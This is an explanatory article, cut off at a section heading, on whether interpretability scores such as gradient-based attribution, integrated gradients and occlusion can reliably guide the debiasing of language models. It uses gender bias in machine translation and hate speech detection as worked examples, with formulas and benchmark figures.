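# Using interpretability scores to guide the debiasing of language models, and testing whether they can be relied on

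## How a score from inside a model could guide the repair of its bias

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and much machine translation, often treat people differently according to gender, race or religion. Developers can try to correct this by training a model further, changing its input, or altering its internal computations. Some researchers decide where to make the correction using interpretability scores, which are numbers they compute from a model's internals, or from its response to altered inputs, to show what an output depended on.

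The bias shows up in the Spanish translation of one English sentence: "The mechanic gave the clerk a present because she won the lottery." A translator has to choose between *el mecánico* (male) and *la mecánica* (female), and the only clue is the word "she". *A Tale of Pronouns* (Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2023) shows a language model answering with "El mecánico le dio un regalo al empleado porque ganó la lotería", which makes both people men. The sentence follows the pattern used in WinoMT, a benchmark (a standard set of test items) for gender in translation. WinoMT takes "she" to mean the mechanic, though English grammar also allows it to mean the clerk. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of the two collections behind WinoMT, and some of its sentences have no syntactic cue to whom the pronoun means, so a reader has to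 go by what is plausible. The model's translation is wrong on either reading, since a female clerk would be *la empleada*.

A language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. It translates by continuing the user's text, called the prompt. In this case, the prompt was the English sentence followed by "Translate this to Spanish?" A prompt can also include few-shot examples, which are solved cases of the same task placed before the real one. The model tends to follow their pattern, although its parameters don't change. If the prompt opens with a few English sentences about women in various trades, each with a correct Spanish translation, the model may well translate the next "mechanic" as *la mecánica*.

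Errors such as a wrong ending amount to social bias when they are systematic, so that the model treats or portrays people differently according to their group. Newer models still have this problem. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2025 ChatGPT translated a housekeeper referred to as "he" in English into the Italian feminine, and a farmer referred to as "she" into the masculine. The bias does not always favour men. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026), OLMo 3, a fully open model, wrote short life stories of workers whose gender the prompt left open. It produced more women than US labour statistics would predict, except in heavily male-dominated occupations. More training does not reliably remove bias, since each later stage raised the odds of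 a female character, to about three times those of the base model, while the stereotyped differences between occupations persisted.

Debiasing is any change to a prompt, a model's internals or its training that is meant to reduce a measured bias.

### The main kinds of score

Attribution on input words gives each word a number for its contribution to an output. In the Spanish mechanic example, the number of interest is the one for "she". Attention weights, which the network itself computes as it runs, set how much the processing of one word draws on each of the others. Attribution on neurons measures how much single units inside the network contribute to the output. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers between input and output, to see whether it can predict a property such as the gender of the person in the sentence.

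Some of these scores are stronger evidence than others. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to locate a behaviour inside a model, rates the causal strength of probes as weak. It rates gradient-based attribution, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in a word or unit, as moderate, and reserves "strong" for methods that alter a component and record what happens to the output. A probe might find the mechanic's gender in the activations even though the model doesn't use it to choose between *el* and *la*.

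### What the scores promise

Developers usually repair bias by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a balanced set of examples. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) contrasts this with methods that intervene only while the model is running, by carefully wording the prompt or adjusting the model's activations. According to *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), fine-tuning has become increasingly impractical for large models because of the time and computing power it takes. That paper's method uses attribution to find the neurons behind differences in output between demographic groups, then changes the activations directly, without retraining the model or changing the prompt. Attanasio and colleagues called the attribution score on the pronoun a "reliable proxy" for a model overlooking it. They used that score to choose just four sentences, had people translate them, and put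 them in the prompt.

In both cases, a developer who knows where the bias arises can make a small change there and leave the rest of the model alone. The score may also reduce the need for labelled data (examples that people have marked with the right answer), because computing it for "she" requires no reference translation.

Someone must still decide that "she" is the word that should matter and find the word for the mechanic in the Spanish output. Most of these scores also require access to the model's parameters, so Attanasio and colleagues measured the bias of GPT-3.5, a closed commercial model, but computed no attributions for it. Outsiders who want to repair a closed model are limited to scores that depend only on its responses to altered inputs.

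### Four links between a score and a repair

The reasoning that leads from a score to a successful repair has four links:

1. The score reflects what the model used in producing its output.
2. That use, or its absence, is the bias in question.
3. Intervening where the score points reduces the bias.
4. It does so better than the same intervention placed without the score.

For the mechanic, this means that "she" had little influence on the choice of *el mecánico* when its number is low (link 1), and that this lack of influence is why the model mistranslates women (link 2). Solved examples with low numbers must then make the model translate women correctly more often (link 3), and must help more than other solved examples would (link 4).

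Link 1 may not hold because attribution methods are themselves biased. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) documents methods that systematically assign importance to particular words or input positions, and that disagree with one another. If a method tends to give small scores to words in the middle of a sentence, a small score on "she" may reflect only the word's position.

Link 2 depends on the task, which determines whether a high or a low score is the warning sign. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, study models that decide whether an online comment is hate speech. They focus on identity words, such as "Muslim" or "Black", which mark a person's group. The decision should not depend on such a word alone, so a high score on it is a warning sign. In translation, a low score on "she" is the warning sign, because the output should depend on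 that word.

Even there, a model can ignore the pronoun and still get the gender right. A model that always writes the masculine form will translate every sentence with "he" correctly without using the pronoun. Manna and colleagues measured how common this is by comparing pairs of sentences that differ only in "he" or "she". Llama 2, a general-purpose model, chose the right Italian gender in 48.9% of sentences but got both members of a pair right only 13.1% of the time. For TowerInstruct, a descendant of Llama 2 tuned for translation, the figures were 58.6% and 36.7%. The pronoun should therefore have a low score in many correct translations as well as in wrong ones.

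Testing link 3 requires making the intervention and measuring the bias again. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) did this for a method that scores attention heads, the units of a network that compute attention weights, and switches off those that score high for unfair answers but not for fair ones. An answer counted as unfair if the model picked one group when asked, for instance, whether men or women are more trustworthy. Switching off the selected heads did not lower the rate of unfair answers in any of the usable runs, which covered two models. In one other run the rate appeared to fall by 12.7 percentage points, but 31% of the answers were impossible to classify, and Alam excluded the run because the intervention had damaged the model. A damaged model picks a group less often, which can look like fairness if the answers are counted carelessly.

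Link 4 is the easiest to overlook because an intervention can work even if the score contributed nothing. Suppose a model gives the right gender in 50 of 100 test sentences about women. A team computes the score on "she" for a separate pool of sentences about women in various jobs, takes the four with the lowest scores, has a translator put them into correct Spanish, and adds the four sentence pairs to the prompt. The model now gets 70 of the 100 right. The intervention has reduced the bias, so link 3 holds. A colleague then picks four sentences from the same pool at random, gives them to the same translator, and repeats the test. The model again gets 70 right. It improved because it saw a few women with feminine job titles, which any four sentences from the pool would have supplied. Link 4 fails because the team could have got the same result without computing the scores.

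The colleague's run is a matched control, meaning that it differs from the guided run only in not using the score. If the team had compared the guided run only with the model's original performance, it would have credited the score with all 20 newly correct sentences.

A single control run may not be enough either. A second random draw might have produced 62 or 76, and those results would have led the team to opposite conclusions about the score. Alam found this kind of spread in Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the two models, which gave unfair answers 76% of the time with no heads switched off. When Alam switched off heads drawn at random from the same layers as the selected ones, the rate ranged from 64% to 100%, depending on the draw.

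Link 4 can also hold while link 1 fails. If the sentences with the lowest scores were also the longest, and long examples taught translation better, then choosing by score would beat choosing at random for reasons unrelated to the pronoun. Wang and colleagues report a related result from hate speech detection, where an attribution method's success at picking out biased verdicts did not depend on its faithfulness, that is, on how well it reflected what the model had computed. This matters even to someone who only wants a fairer model, because a score that works for an unknown reason can stop working when the sentences or the model change, and nobody will know beforehand when that is likely to happen.

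### Three jobs for a score

Researchers studying bias have used interpretability scores to flag individual outputs that are likely to be biased, to rank whole models by how biased they are, and to choose an intervention. Flagging requires only that the score rise and fall with the bias within one model. Ranking also requires that scores mean the same thing across models. Choosing an intervention requires a causal connection, so that changing the part of the model the score identifies also changes the biased behaviour.

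Wang and colleagues tried all three in hate speech detection with differing results, and flagging worked. They took 4,000 verdicts by the model Qwen3-4B on comments that mention race, scored the identity words with one of the gradient-based methods, and split the verdicts into a high-scoring half and a low-scoring half. When they replaced the group in the comment with another, the model's confidence in its verdict changed by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the high-scoring half and 0.09 in the low-scoring half.

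The researchers compared ordinary and debiased versions of the same models and found that a low average attribution score on identity words did not reliably identify the fairest version. No attribution method consistently matched swapping the groups in a small validation set and measuring the change directly. Swapping ranked the versions of Qwen3-4B in exactly the right order, and it often takes less compute than the attributions. Wang and colleagues suggest that debiasing changes how a model's attributions behave, so scores from debiased and ordinary models are no longer comparable. If they are right, a score can be a good guide to which of a model's outputs to distrust even if it doesn't help much in choosing which model to deploy.

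For the third job, they added a training penalty that grew with the scores on identity words. This reduced several measures of bias, most consistently the differences between groups in how often the model missed hate speech, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. They compared the penalised models with ordinarily trained ones and with models debiased by established methods. The results are good evidence for link 3 in this setting but weaker evidence for link 4, which requires a comparison with the same kind of penalty placed without using the score. The penalty also applies to every identity word on a predetermined list, so the score does not have to pick out a few sentences or neurons from thousands. In the translation example, that selection is all the score contributes.

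## Deciding what counts as bias and measuring it

To learn whether a low score on "she" goes with biased translation, a researcher needs both the score for each sentence and a measure of that sentence's bias that does not use the score. Using the score alone would make the argument circular. A team that defined bias as a low score on "she" could train the model until the score rose and report success, even if the model still translated every female mechanic as *el mecánico*.

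Measures that look only at a model's outputs are also proxies. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019) introduce the WinoMT benchmark in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* and write that it serves "only as a proxy estimation" of gender bias. But readers see a wrong gender ending in a translation, whereas a low attribution score on a pronoun matters to them only if it leads to such an error.

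### Swap tests and gaps between groups

Wang and colleagues use the term individual unfairness for the change in a model's confidence when they swap the group in a comment. The formula for this swap test is:

$$\mathrm{IU}(x) = \left|\, f(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f(x^{(g')}) \,\right|$$

Here $x$ is a comment that mentions group $g$, $G$ is the set of groups, $x^{(g')}$ is the same comment with $g$ replaced by $g'$, and $f$ is the probability the model assigns to the verdict it gave on the original comment. Suppose the model judges a comment about Muslims hateful with probability 0.80. The probability is 0.60 when the comment mentions Christians instead, and 0.70 when it mentions Jews. The average of those two is 0.65, so the individual unfairness is 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

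The formula averages the scores before taking the difference, so opposite changes can cancel out. If the swapped versions had scored 0.70 and 0.90, the result would have been zero even though both scores changed. The comment also has to make sense after the swap, which is hard to achieve when it is about Ramadan.

Group disparity needs no swapping. It compares how well the model does on real comments about each group:

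$$\mathrm{Disp} = \sum_{g \in G} \left|\, m_g - \overline{m} \,\right|$$

The quantity $m_g$ can be the model's accuracy, false positive rate (the share of harmless comments that it flags) or false negative rate (the share of hateful comments that it misses) for group $g$. The average over groups is $\overline{m}$. If the model flags 10% of harmless comments about Black people and 4% of those about white people, the average is 7% and the disparity is 3 + 3 = 6 points.

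A model can be equally accurate for two groups but make different kinds of errors, since it might wrongly flag one group's comments as often as it misses abuse against the other. One debiasing method that Wang and colleagues tried on BERT, a small older language model, brought the accuracy disparity for race to 0.00, but the false positive rates still differed by 3.90 points and the false negative rates by 7.98.

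Swap-test results and group gaps can also move in opposite directions. When the researchers trained BERT on extra copies of its training examples with the groups swapped, average individual unfairness for race fell from 3.17 to 0.50 points, but the disparity in false positives rose from 0.50 to 5.88 and the disparity in false negatives rose from 10.04 to 18.45. This can happen because real comments about different groups also differ in topic and wording, so a model can ignore the identity word and still make more mistakes on comments about one group.

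Group disparities are also unstable. Ranking models by their disparities on a validation set predicted their ranking on the test set no better than chance, possibly because the validation sets were small (500 comments each for race and gender, 200 for religion).

### What an unbiased model should do

*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* gives two definitions of an unbiased model, according to whether the prompt states a person's group. When it does, the paper requires *demographic-invariant generation*:

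$$P(y \mid g(d)) \approx P(y \mid g(d')) \quad \text{for all groups } d, d'$$

where $g(d)$ is a prompt that mentions group $d$ and $y$ is the output. A model that continues "Her mother was very" with "gentle" 30% of the time, and "Her father was very" with the same word 10% of the time, fails this condition.

When the prompt contains only a cue that people associate with a group, such as "doctor" or "nurse", the paper requires *stereotype-free inference*:

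$$P(d \mid x) \approx P(d' \mid x) \quad \text{for all groups } d, d'$$

A model that completes "The doctor is likely a" with "man" 70% of the time and "woman" 30% of the time counts as biased. The paper measures the skew by entropy, $H = -\sum_d p_d \log p_d$, which is highest when the probabilities are equal. In bits, an even split between two groups gives 1, a 70/30 split gives 0.88, and certainty gives 0.

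Even a perfect translator would fail the criterion of demographic-invariant generation, because "he" and "she" call for different Spanish words. Stereotype-free inference applies to translation, but only where the English doesn't specify gender. It also requires choosing an ideal to compare the model with. The study of OLMo 3's life stories used US labour statistics, and by that standard a story about a mechanic of unspecified gender should usually feature a man.

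### WinoMT and its two gaps

WinoMT has 3,888 template sentences, of which 1,826 refer to a man, 1,822 to a woman and 240 to someone of unstated gender. The translation system being tested translates each sentence, then a program finds the translated word for the profession and reads its gender from the article or ending. This method doesn't need reference translations. Stanovsky and colleagues had native speakers check 100 sentences for each system and language. The speakers agreed with the program 87% of the time on average, and with one another 90% of the time.

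The benchmark yields three numbers:

- accuracy, the share of sentences in which the profession has the right gender;
- the male–female gap, $\Delta_G = F_1(\text{male}) - F_1(\text{female})$;
- the stereotype gap, $\Delta_S = F_1(\text{stereotypical}) - F_1(\text{anti-stereotypical})$, where a female nurse counts as stereotypical and a female doctor as anti-stereotypical.

$F_1$ combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. For men, precision is the share of masculine translations that should be masculine, and recall is the share of men whom the system translates as men. Suppose a system translates 100 sentences with "he" and 100 with "she", and writes the masculine in 90 of the "he" sentences and 70 of the "she" sentences, and the feminine in the rest. Its accuracy is (90 + 30)/200, or 60%. For men, precision is 90/160 and recall is 90/100, so $F_1$ is 69.2%. For women, precision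 is 30/40 and recall is 30/100, so $F_1$ is 42.9%. The gap in $F_1$ between men and women is 26.3 points.

Some later work, such as *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation with Target Gender Annotations* (2020), computes the stereotype gap from accuracy instead of $F_1$. If the system above gets 80 of the 100 stereotypical sentences right and 40 of the 100 others, the gap computed this way is 40 points. Papers may therefore use the same symbol for figures that are not comparable. A lower figure is also not always better. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) points out that large negative gaps, which indicate a bias towards feminine or anti-stereotypical translations, are as undesirable as large positive ones.

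A small stereotype gap may only mean that a system translates stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences equally badly. A system that always used the masculine would be right in 1,826 of 3,888 cases (47.0%), but it would have no stereotype gap because men and women are equally common in both kinds of sentence. In 2019 the commercial translator SYSTRAN had the same 47.0% accuracy from English into Arabic, with the smallest stereotype gap in the study (5.3 points) and the largest male–female gap (49.4). Microsoft Translator had the highest accuracy, 74.1% into German, and no male–female gap, but its stereotype gap was 30.2. SYSTRAN would therefore look much fairer to anyone who compared only stereotype gaps.

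Accuracy has a different weakness, since a translation can be right for a bad reason. When Stanovsky and colleagues put "pretty" before the women's professions and "handsome" before the men's, Google Translate's accuracy into Spanish rose from 53.1% to 63.5%. The pronouns already indicated each person's gender, but accuracy rose because a stereotype about adjectives offset the one about professions.

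### Getting both pronouns right

Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, designed minimal pair accuracy to separate use of the pronoun from lucky defaults. They took 1,584 pairs of WinoMT sentences that differ only in "he" or "she", and counted a pair as right only if both translations had the right gender:

$$\mathrm{MPA} = \frac{\text{pairs with both translations right}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

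This is a swap test in which the output should change. A system that always writes the masculine gets half of the sentences right and none of the pairs. A system that gets 65% of the sentences right can have a minimal pair accuracy anywhere from 30% to 65%, depending on how often its correct answers fall in the same pair.

The 2025 study tested three dedicated translation models on English-to-Italian translation, and Manna and colleagues added Llama 2 and two models derived from it in 2026. Each stereotype gap below is the difference in accuracy between their stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sets.

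| Model | Accuracy | Stereotype gap | Minimal pair accuracy | Correct pairs that involve stereotypically female jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 42.6% | 21.5 | 6.1% | 82.3% |
| NLLB-200 | 57.0% | 27.6 | 30.2% | 69.1% |
| mBART | 60.9% | 22.6 | 38.5% | 61.9% |
| Llama 2 | 48.9% | 24.7 | 13.1% | 73.4% |
| TowerBase | 47.4% | 28.6 | 12.3% | 77.4% |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6% | 26.2 | 36.7% | 50.4% |

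OPUS-MT has the lowest plain and minimal pair accuracy of the six models, and the smallest stereotype gap. Minimal pair accuracy ranks the models in the same order as plain accuracy, so it adds little for someone who only wants to pick the best one. It does show, though, how rarely the pronoun determines a model's output. mBART got 65.3% of the paired sentences right, but got both sentences right in only 38.5% of pairs, which is closer to the lowest value possible at that accuracy (about 31%) than to the highest.

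The last column helps locate the failure. Most models could use the masculine form for a housekeeper when the sentence had "he", but seldom used the feminine form for a mechanic when it had "she". Llama 2 and TowerBase never wrote *la meccanica*. TowerInstruct did about equally well on both kinds of job.

The program that identifies gender in the Italian translations is a source of error. It found no gender in 9.4% of Llama 2's translations and 12.8% of TowerInstruct's, and the scoring counts them all as mistakes.

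### Sentences that leave the gender open

When the English sentence uses "they", the pronoun doesn't show the mechanic's gender, so neither accuracy nor minimal pair accuracy applies. Manna and colleagues replaced the pronouns in WinoMT with "they" and measured what they call prior bias, the split between masculine and feminine among translations with a detectable gender. Llama 2 used the masculine 85.3% of the time and TowerInstruct 75.2%. An even split over the whole set would not prove a model fair, because a model that made every mechanic a man and every housekeeper a woman could also produce a 50/50 split.

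Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, avoid this by looking at each sentence separately. In their view an unbiased model should give the masculine and feminine equal probability when the gender is open. They draw 128 translations of a sentence from the model and compute a form of entropy that rises as the translations become less alike. The entropy should be higher for the "they" version of a sentence than for the "he" and "she" versions, so relative entropy should be negative:

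$$\Delta H = \frac{H_{\text{clear}} - H_{\text{ambiguous}}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(H_{\text{clear}} + H_{\text{ambiguous}})}$$

For OPUS-MT translating into Spanish, the entropy was 1.23 on clear sentences and 1.12 on ambiguous ones, which gives +0.09. The model was therefore more certain when the sentence gave it less information. For Tower+, a newer and larger model, translating into French, the entropy was 2.72 on clear sentences and 3.46 on ambiguous ones. The formula gives –0.24 for that pair, although the paper reports the plain difference, –0.74.

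One of their test sentences is about a mechanic who called to say that the repair was complete. When the sentence used "they", OPUS-MT translated the mechanic as masculine every time in all four languages tested. When it used "she", 43 of the 128 Spanish translations were feminine. The researchers then applied a debiasing method that removes gender from the model's representation of profession words. For the "she" sentence, feminine translations rose to 55 in Spanish and from 72 to all 128 in Ukrainian. But the Ukrainian "they" sentence also became feminine every time. Counting feminine forms would make that change look like an improvement, even though relative entropy shows a new bias toward feminine forms.

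Models that did well on clear sentences were not always suitably uncertain on ambiguous ones, and debiasing affected the two results differently. For OPUS-MT, debiasing lowered relative entropy from 0.20 to 0.11 in translation into French but raised it from –0.08 to +0.08 in translation into Russian, while gender accuracy barely changed in either language.

This kind of entropy responds to any variation in the translations, including a choice between synonyms. To check that it captures gender, Staliūnaitė and colleagues took sentences that make the gender clear and used the same method to compare how surprising the correctly and wrongly gendered translations are to a model. On WinoMT, the result correlated strongly with gender accuracy (rank correlation –0.84, negative as expected). On a second dataset, they found no significant correlation. They attributed this partly to the dataset's "wrong"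 translations being gender-neutral, and so not actually wrong.

### When measures disagree

Before chatbots, much research on bias measured the embeddings of words, the lists of numbers that represent them inside a model. The usual tool was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which for each word $w$ computes

$$s(w, A, B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

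where $A$ might be career words, $B$ family words, and the cosine measures how similar two embeddings are. If male words average +0.2 and female words –0.1, men are closer to careers by 0.3, which the test then divides by a standard deviation.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether bias in word embeddings predicts bias in the systems built on them. They raised and lowered the bias in the embeddings, trained hundreds of systems on the altered versions, and measured the gaps between groups in hate speech detection and coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to). No correlation held across tasks and languages. There was a moderate correlation for coreference with one of the two kinds of embedding. For gender bias in Spanish hate speech detection, no condition showed a positive correlation.

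Later tests suggest that internal and application measures of bias correlated poorly partly because they measured different things. When *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) took the WEAT word lists from the application's own test data, the correlation became moderate to high for coreference but stayed near zero for hate speech. Even where the correlation was high, a WEAT score of 0 corresponded to a remaining gap of about 0.1 in $F_1$. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal measure that had correlated strongly with application bias and found that the correlation vanished ($r^2$ = 0.025) when the internal measure came from a different dataset. An internal measure may therefore predict behaviour only on the data used to validate it, and attribution scores may have the same limitation.

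A model's answers to questions about a group are an equally poor guide to its decisions. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) had eight current models guess people's social status from Chilean surnames, then rate applicants who differed only in surname. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored elite surnames 62 points out of 100 higher for status than common ones, but its ratings of the applicants barely differed. Across the eight models, the correlation between status association and decisions was 0.20, which can't be distinguished from zero with so few models.

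Even tests based only on outputs rank models differently, as Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) found for several widely used methods in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten tests of occupational gender bias on ten leading models. Eight tests found bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance (0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Similar models are hard to rank, so the researchers added six weaker ones. Several tests then gave more consistent results individually but still did not agree with one another. The study included too few models to rule out weak agreement, but it suggests that the tests measure different things.

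The measured bias depended heavily on the format of the question. The models wrote stereotyped descriptions of people in open-ended responses, but favoured women when they had to choose between two equal job candidates. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) likewise reports models that look almost unbiased in one format and strongly biased when they must compare groups.

### Matching the measure to the harm

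Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues argue that the choice of measure depends on whom each type of error harms. When a hate speech filter has more false positives for one group, it censors harmless speech, as other researchers have found for African-American English, while more false negatives leave the group exposed to abuse. A platform worried about censorship should compare false positive rates, and the BERT results above show why it should not rely on low individual unfairness instead. The swap test suits complaints that a particular comment would have stayed up if it had mentioned someone else.

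A model that screens job applicants should be tested on choosing between applicants, since the stories it writes may show the opposite bias. Refusals should be counted separately. Claude Sonnet 4 declined every time Guey and colleagues asked it to choose between a man and a woman for a job, though it seldom declined to choose between applicants from different social classes. The researchers argue against scoring such refusals as either neutral or unbiased. The test also has to include enough questions. They estimate that ranking models as similar as these would take about 38 hiring questions rather than the 12 they had, and about 1,000 questions rather than 32 for another of the tests.

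In the mechanic example, the harm is that the translation turns a woman into a man although the sentence contains "she". Accuracy on feminine sentences measures this directly, and minimal pair accuracy helps detect a model that has merely switched its default gender. A team should also measure accuracy on masculine sentences, because TowerInstruct was more accurate than Llama 2 on feminine sentences (52.0% against 23.3%) but less accurate on masculine ones (72.9% against 80.8%). If users often translate sentences with "they", the team also needs to measure the spread of genders for each sentence. It should choose these measures before computing any attribution scores, and apply them to sentences that were not used to choose the repair.

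## Computing attribution scores for identity words

To compute an attribution score for "she", a researcher has to decide which part of the output to explain, which method to use, what to compare the sentence with, and how to reduce a long list of numbers to one. Each decision can change the score, so two teams may get different scores for the same pronoun in the same model even if neither has made a mistake.

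### Choosing the output to explain

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Attribution methods explain a single number, usually the model's probability for one token. They are simple to apply to a classification task such as hate speech detection, where the model can answer in one word. In *Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores*, Zhou, Adel and colleagues (2024) told a generative model to write only the class label, then computed scores for that label. If the model wrote something else, they used the first token of its answer.

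A translation can mark the mechanic's gender in several places. The article is usually the best place to look because it comes first. Once the model has written *la*, the next word is almost bound to be *mecánica*, so "she" may get a low score at the noun only because *la* has already determined the gender. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) found that the article and the noun agreed in gender in 97% to 100% of translations, so looking only at the article loses little. Some articles are ambiguous, though. French *l'artiste* can be a man or a woman, and German *der* is masculine in one grammatical case and feminine in others.

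### Gradients and occlusion

Inside the model, each input token $i$ is a long list of numbers, its embedding $x_i$. Let $f(x)$ be the probability to explain. The gradient

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

has one component for each number in the embedding, and gives the rate at which $f$ changes when that number changes slightly. Researchers either take the gradient's size as the score or multiply the gradient by the embedding:

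$$S_{\text{gradient}} = \lVert g_i \rVert \qquad\qquad S_{\text{input}\times\text{gradient}} = x_i \cdot g_i$$

Only the second formula shows whether "she" made the feminine form more or less likely, because the first gives a size, which is never negative.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the real input:

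$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The suggested baseline for text is a sequence of all-zero embeddings. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the model's output on the real sentence $x$ and its output on the baseline $x'$. This property is called completeness.

Occlusion needs no gradients. It removes a word, or sets its embedding to zero, and records the change:

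$$S_{\text{occlusion}} = f(x) - f(x_{\neg i})$$

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) points out that this directly measures the effect of changing the input, whereas gradients only approximate it.

### A worked example

Suppose that a model's choice between *la mecánica* and *el mecánico* depends on two numbers. The pronoun $a$ is 1 for "she", –1 for "he" and 0 if there is no pronoun. The profession $b$ is 1 for a job that the model associates with men and 0 if there is no profession. The probability of the feminine form is

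$$p = \sigma(3a - 2b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

With a female mechanic, $a = b = 1$ and $p = \sigma(1) = 0.731$. At the baseline, where both inputs are 0, $p = 0.500$.

The slope of $\sigma$ at 1 is 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197, so the gradient is 3 × 0.197 = 0.590 for the pronoun and –2 × 0.197 = –0.393 for the profession. Input × gradient gives the same figures because both inputs equal 1.

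For integrated gradients, both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, so the probability at point $t$ on the line is $\sigma(t)$. The pronoun's score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_a = \int_0^1 3\,\sigma'(t)\,dt = 3\,(0.731 - 0.500) = 0.693$$

and the profession's is –2 × 0.231 = –0.462. They sum to 0.231, which is the change from 0.500 to 0.731.

Occluding the pronoun leaves $\sigma(-2) = 0.119$, a drop of 0.612. Swapping "she" for "he" leaves $\sigma(-5) = 0.007$, a drop of 0.724.

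| Method | Pronoun | Profession | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.590 | –0.393 | How fast does the probability change if this input changes slightly? |
| Integrated gradients | 0.693 | –0.462 | How much of the change from the baseline belongs to this input? |
| Occlusion | 0.612 | –0.222 | How much does the probability drop without this input? |
| Swap | 0.724 | not applicable | How much does the probability drop if "he" replaces "she"? |

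All four numbers for the pronoun are correct. The swap comes closest to what minimal pair accuracy measures, since both compare "she" with "he".

Gradients can also badly understate a word's influence. If the pronoun's coefficient were 10 instead of 3, the model would be almost certain of the feminine form ($\sigma(8) = 0.9997$). The curve is nearly flat there, so the pronoun's gradient is only 0.003, even though removing the pronoun would cut the probability by 0.880. Anyone who took a low score to mean that the model had overlooked "she" would flag this sentence, even though the pronoun determines the prediction. Integrated gradients give the pronoun 0.625, because the line from the baseline passes through the steep part of the curve.

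### What counts as the absence of a word

Integrated gradients depend on the baseline and on the path from it to the input. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths also produce scores that add up to the total change. In the original example, adding the pronoun first raises the probability from 0.500 to 0.953, so the pronoun gets 0.453. Adding the profession first lowers the probability to 0.119, and adding the pronoun then raises it to 0.731, so the pronoun gets 0.612. The Shapley value, another attribution score, averages over all orders and gives the pronoun 0.532. Zhou and colleagues found that an approximation of the Shapley value matched the words people had marked as important better than integrated gradients or attention did, though they worked mostly with small models from before 2020.

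The baseline can also be a real sentence, such as the same sentence with "he". Only the pronoun then differs, so the profession's score is zero and, by completeness, the pronoun's score is the whole change of 0.724. With this baseline, integrated gradients give the same result as the swap test, which requires much less computation.

A row of zeros, by contrast, is not a word, and nobody knows in advance how a model will respond to it. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid it by averaging over every token that could have stood in the same position, weighted by how likely the model finds it there. Their score is

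$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{P(r \mid p_{-i})}$$

where $r$ is the response, $p$ the prompt, and $p_{-i}$ the prompt with token $i$ left unspecified. If the model in the example considered "she" and "he" equally likely and ruled out everything else, the average probability of the feminine would be (0.731 + 0.007)/2 = 0.369, and the pronoun's score would be log(0.731/0.369) = 0.68. In a real sentence about a mechanic, a model that expects "he" would give that pronoun more weight in the average, and the score for "she" would go up.

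### Why the feminine and not the masculine

The probability of *la* depends on much more than gender. The model also has to work out that a noun comes next and that Spanish needs an article before it. Ordinary attribution mixes the evidence for all these decisions. Contrastive attribution isolates one of them by explaining the difference between the chosen token and an alternative:

$$f^*(x) = q(\textit{la} \mid x) - q(\textit{el} \mid x)$$

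Here $q$ is usually the logit, the raw score the model computes for a token before converting all scores into probabilities. Any of the methods above can then use $f^*$ in place of $f$.

Yin and Neubig illustrate this with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2, a language model from 2019, continues with "barking". Input × gradient usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction. Here that word is "from", which explains why the prediction ends in "-ing" but little else. The contrastive version picks out "dog" when explaining why GPT-2 predicted "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" when the alternative is "walking".

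They tested the idea on pairs such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", in which a known word ("Katherine") determines the right answer. Contrastive scores generally ranked that word higher than ordinary scores did, and ordinary scores did not always do better than random ones. The advantage of contrastive scores usually grew with the distance between the known word and the prediction. That should help with sentences like the mechanic example, where "she" comes several words after "mechanic".

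In the worked example, the difference between the feminine and masculine logits is $3a - 2b$. Input × gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion all give the pronoun a score of 3 and the profession a score of –2, and the flat part of the curve no longer affects the scores. In a real network, even the logits are not linear in the inputs, so the methods will still disagree, but using the logit difference removes one reason for disagreement.

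### From many numbers to one

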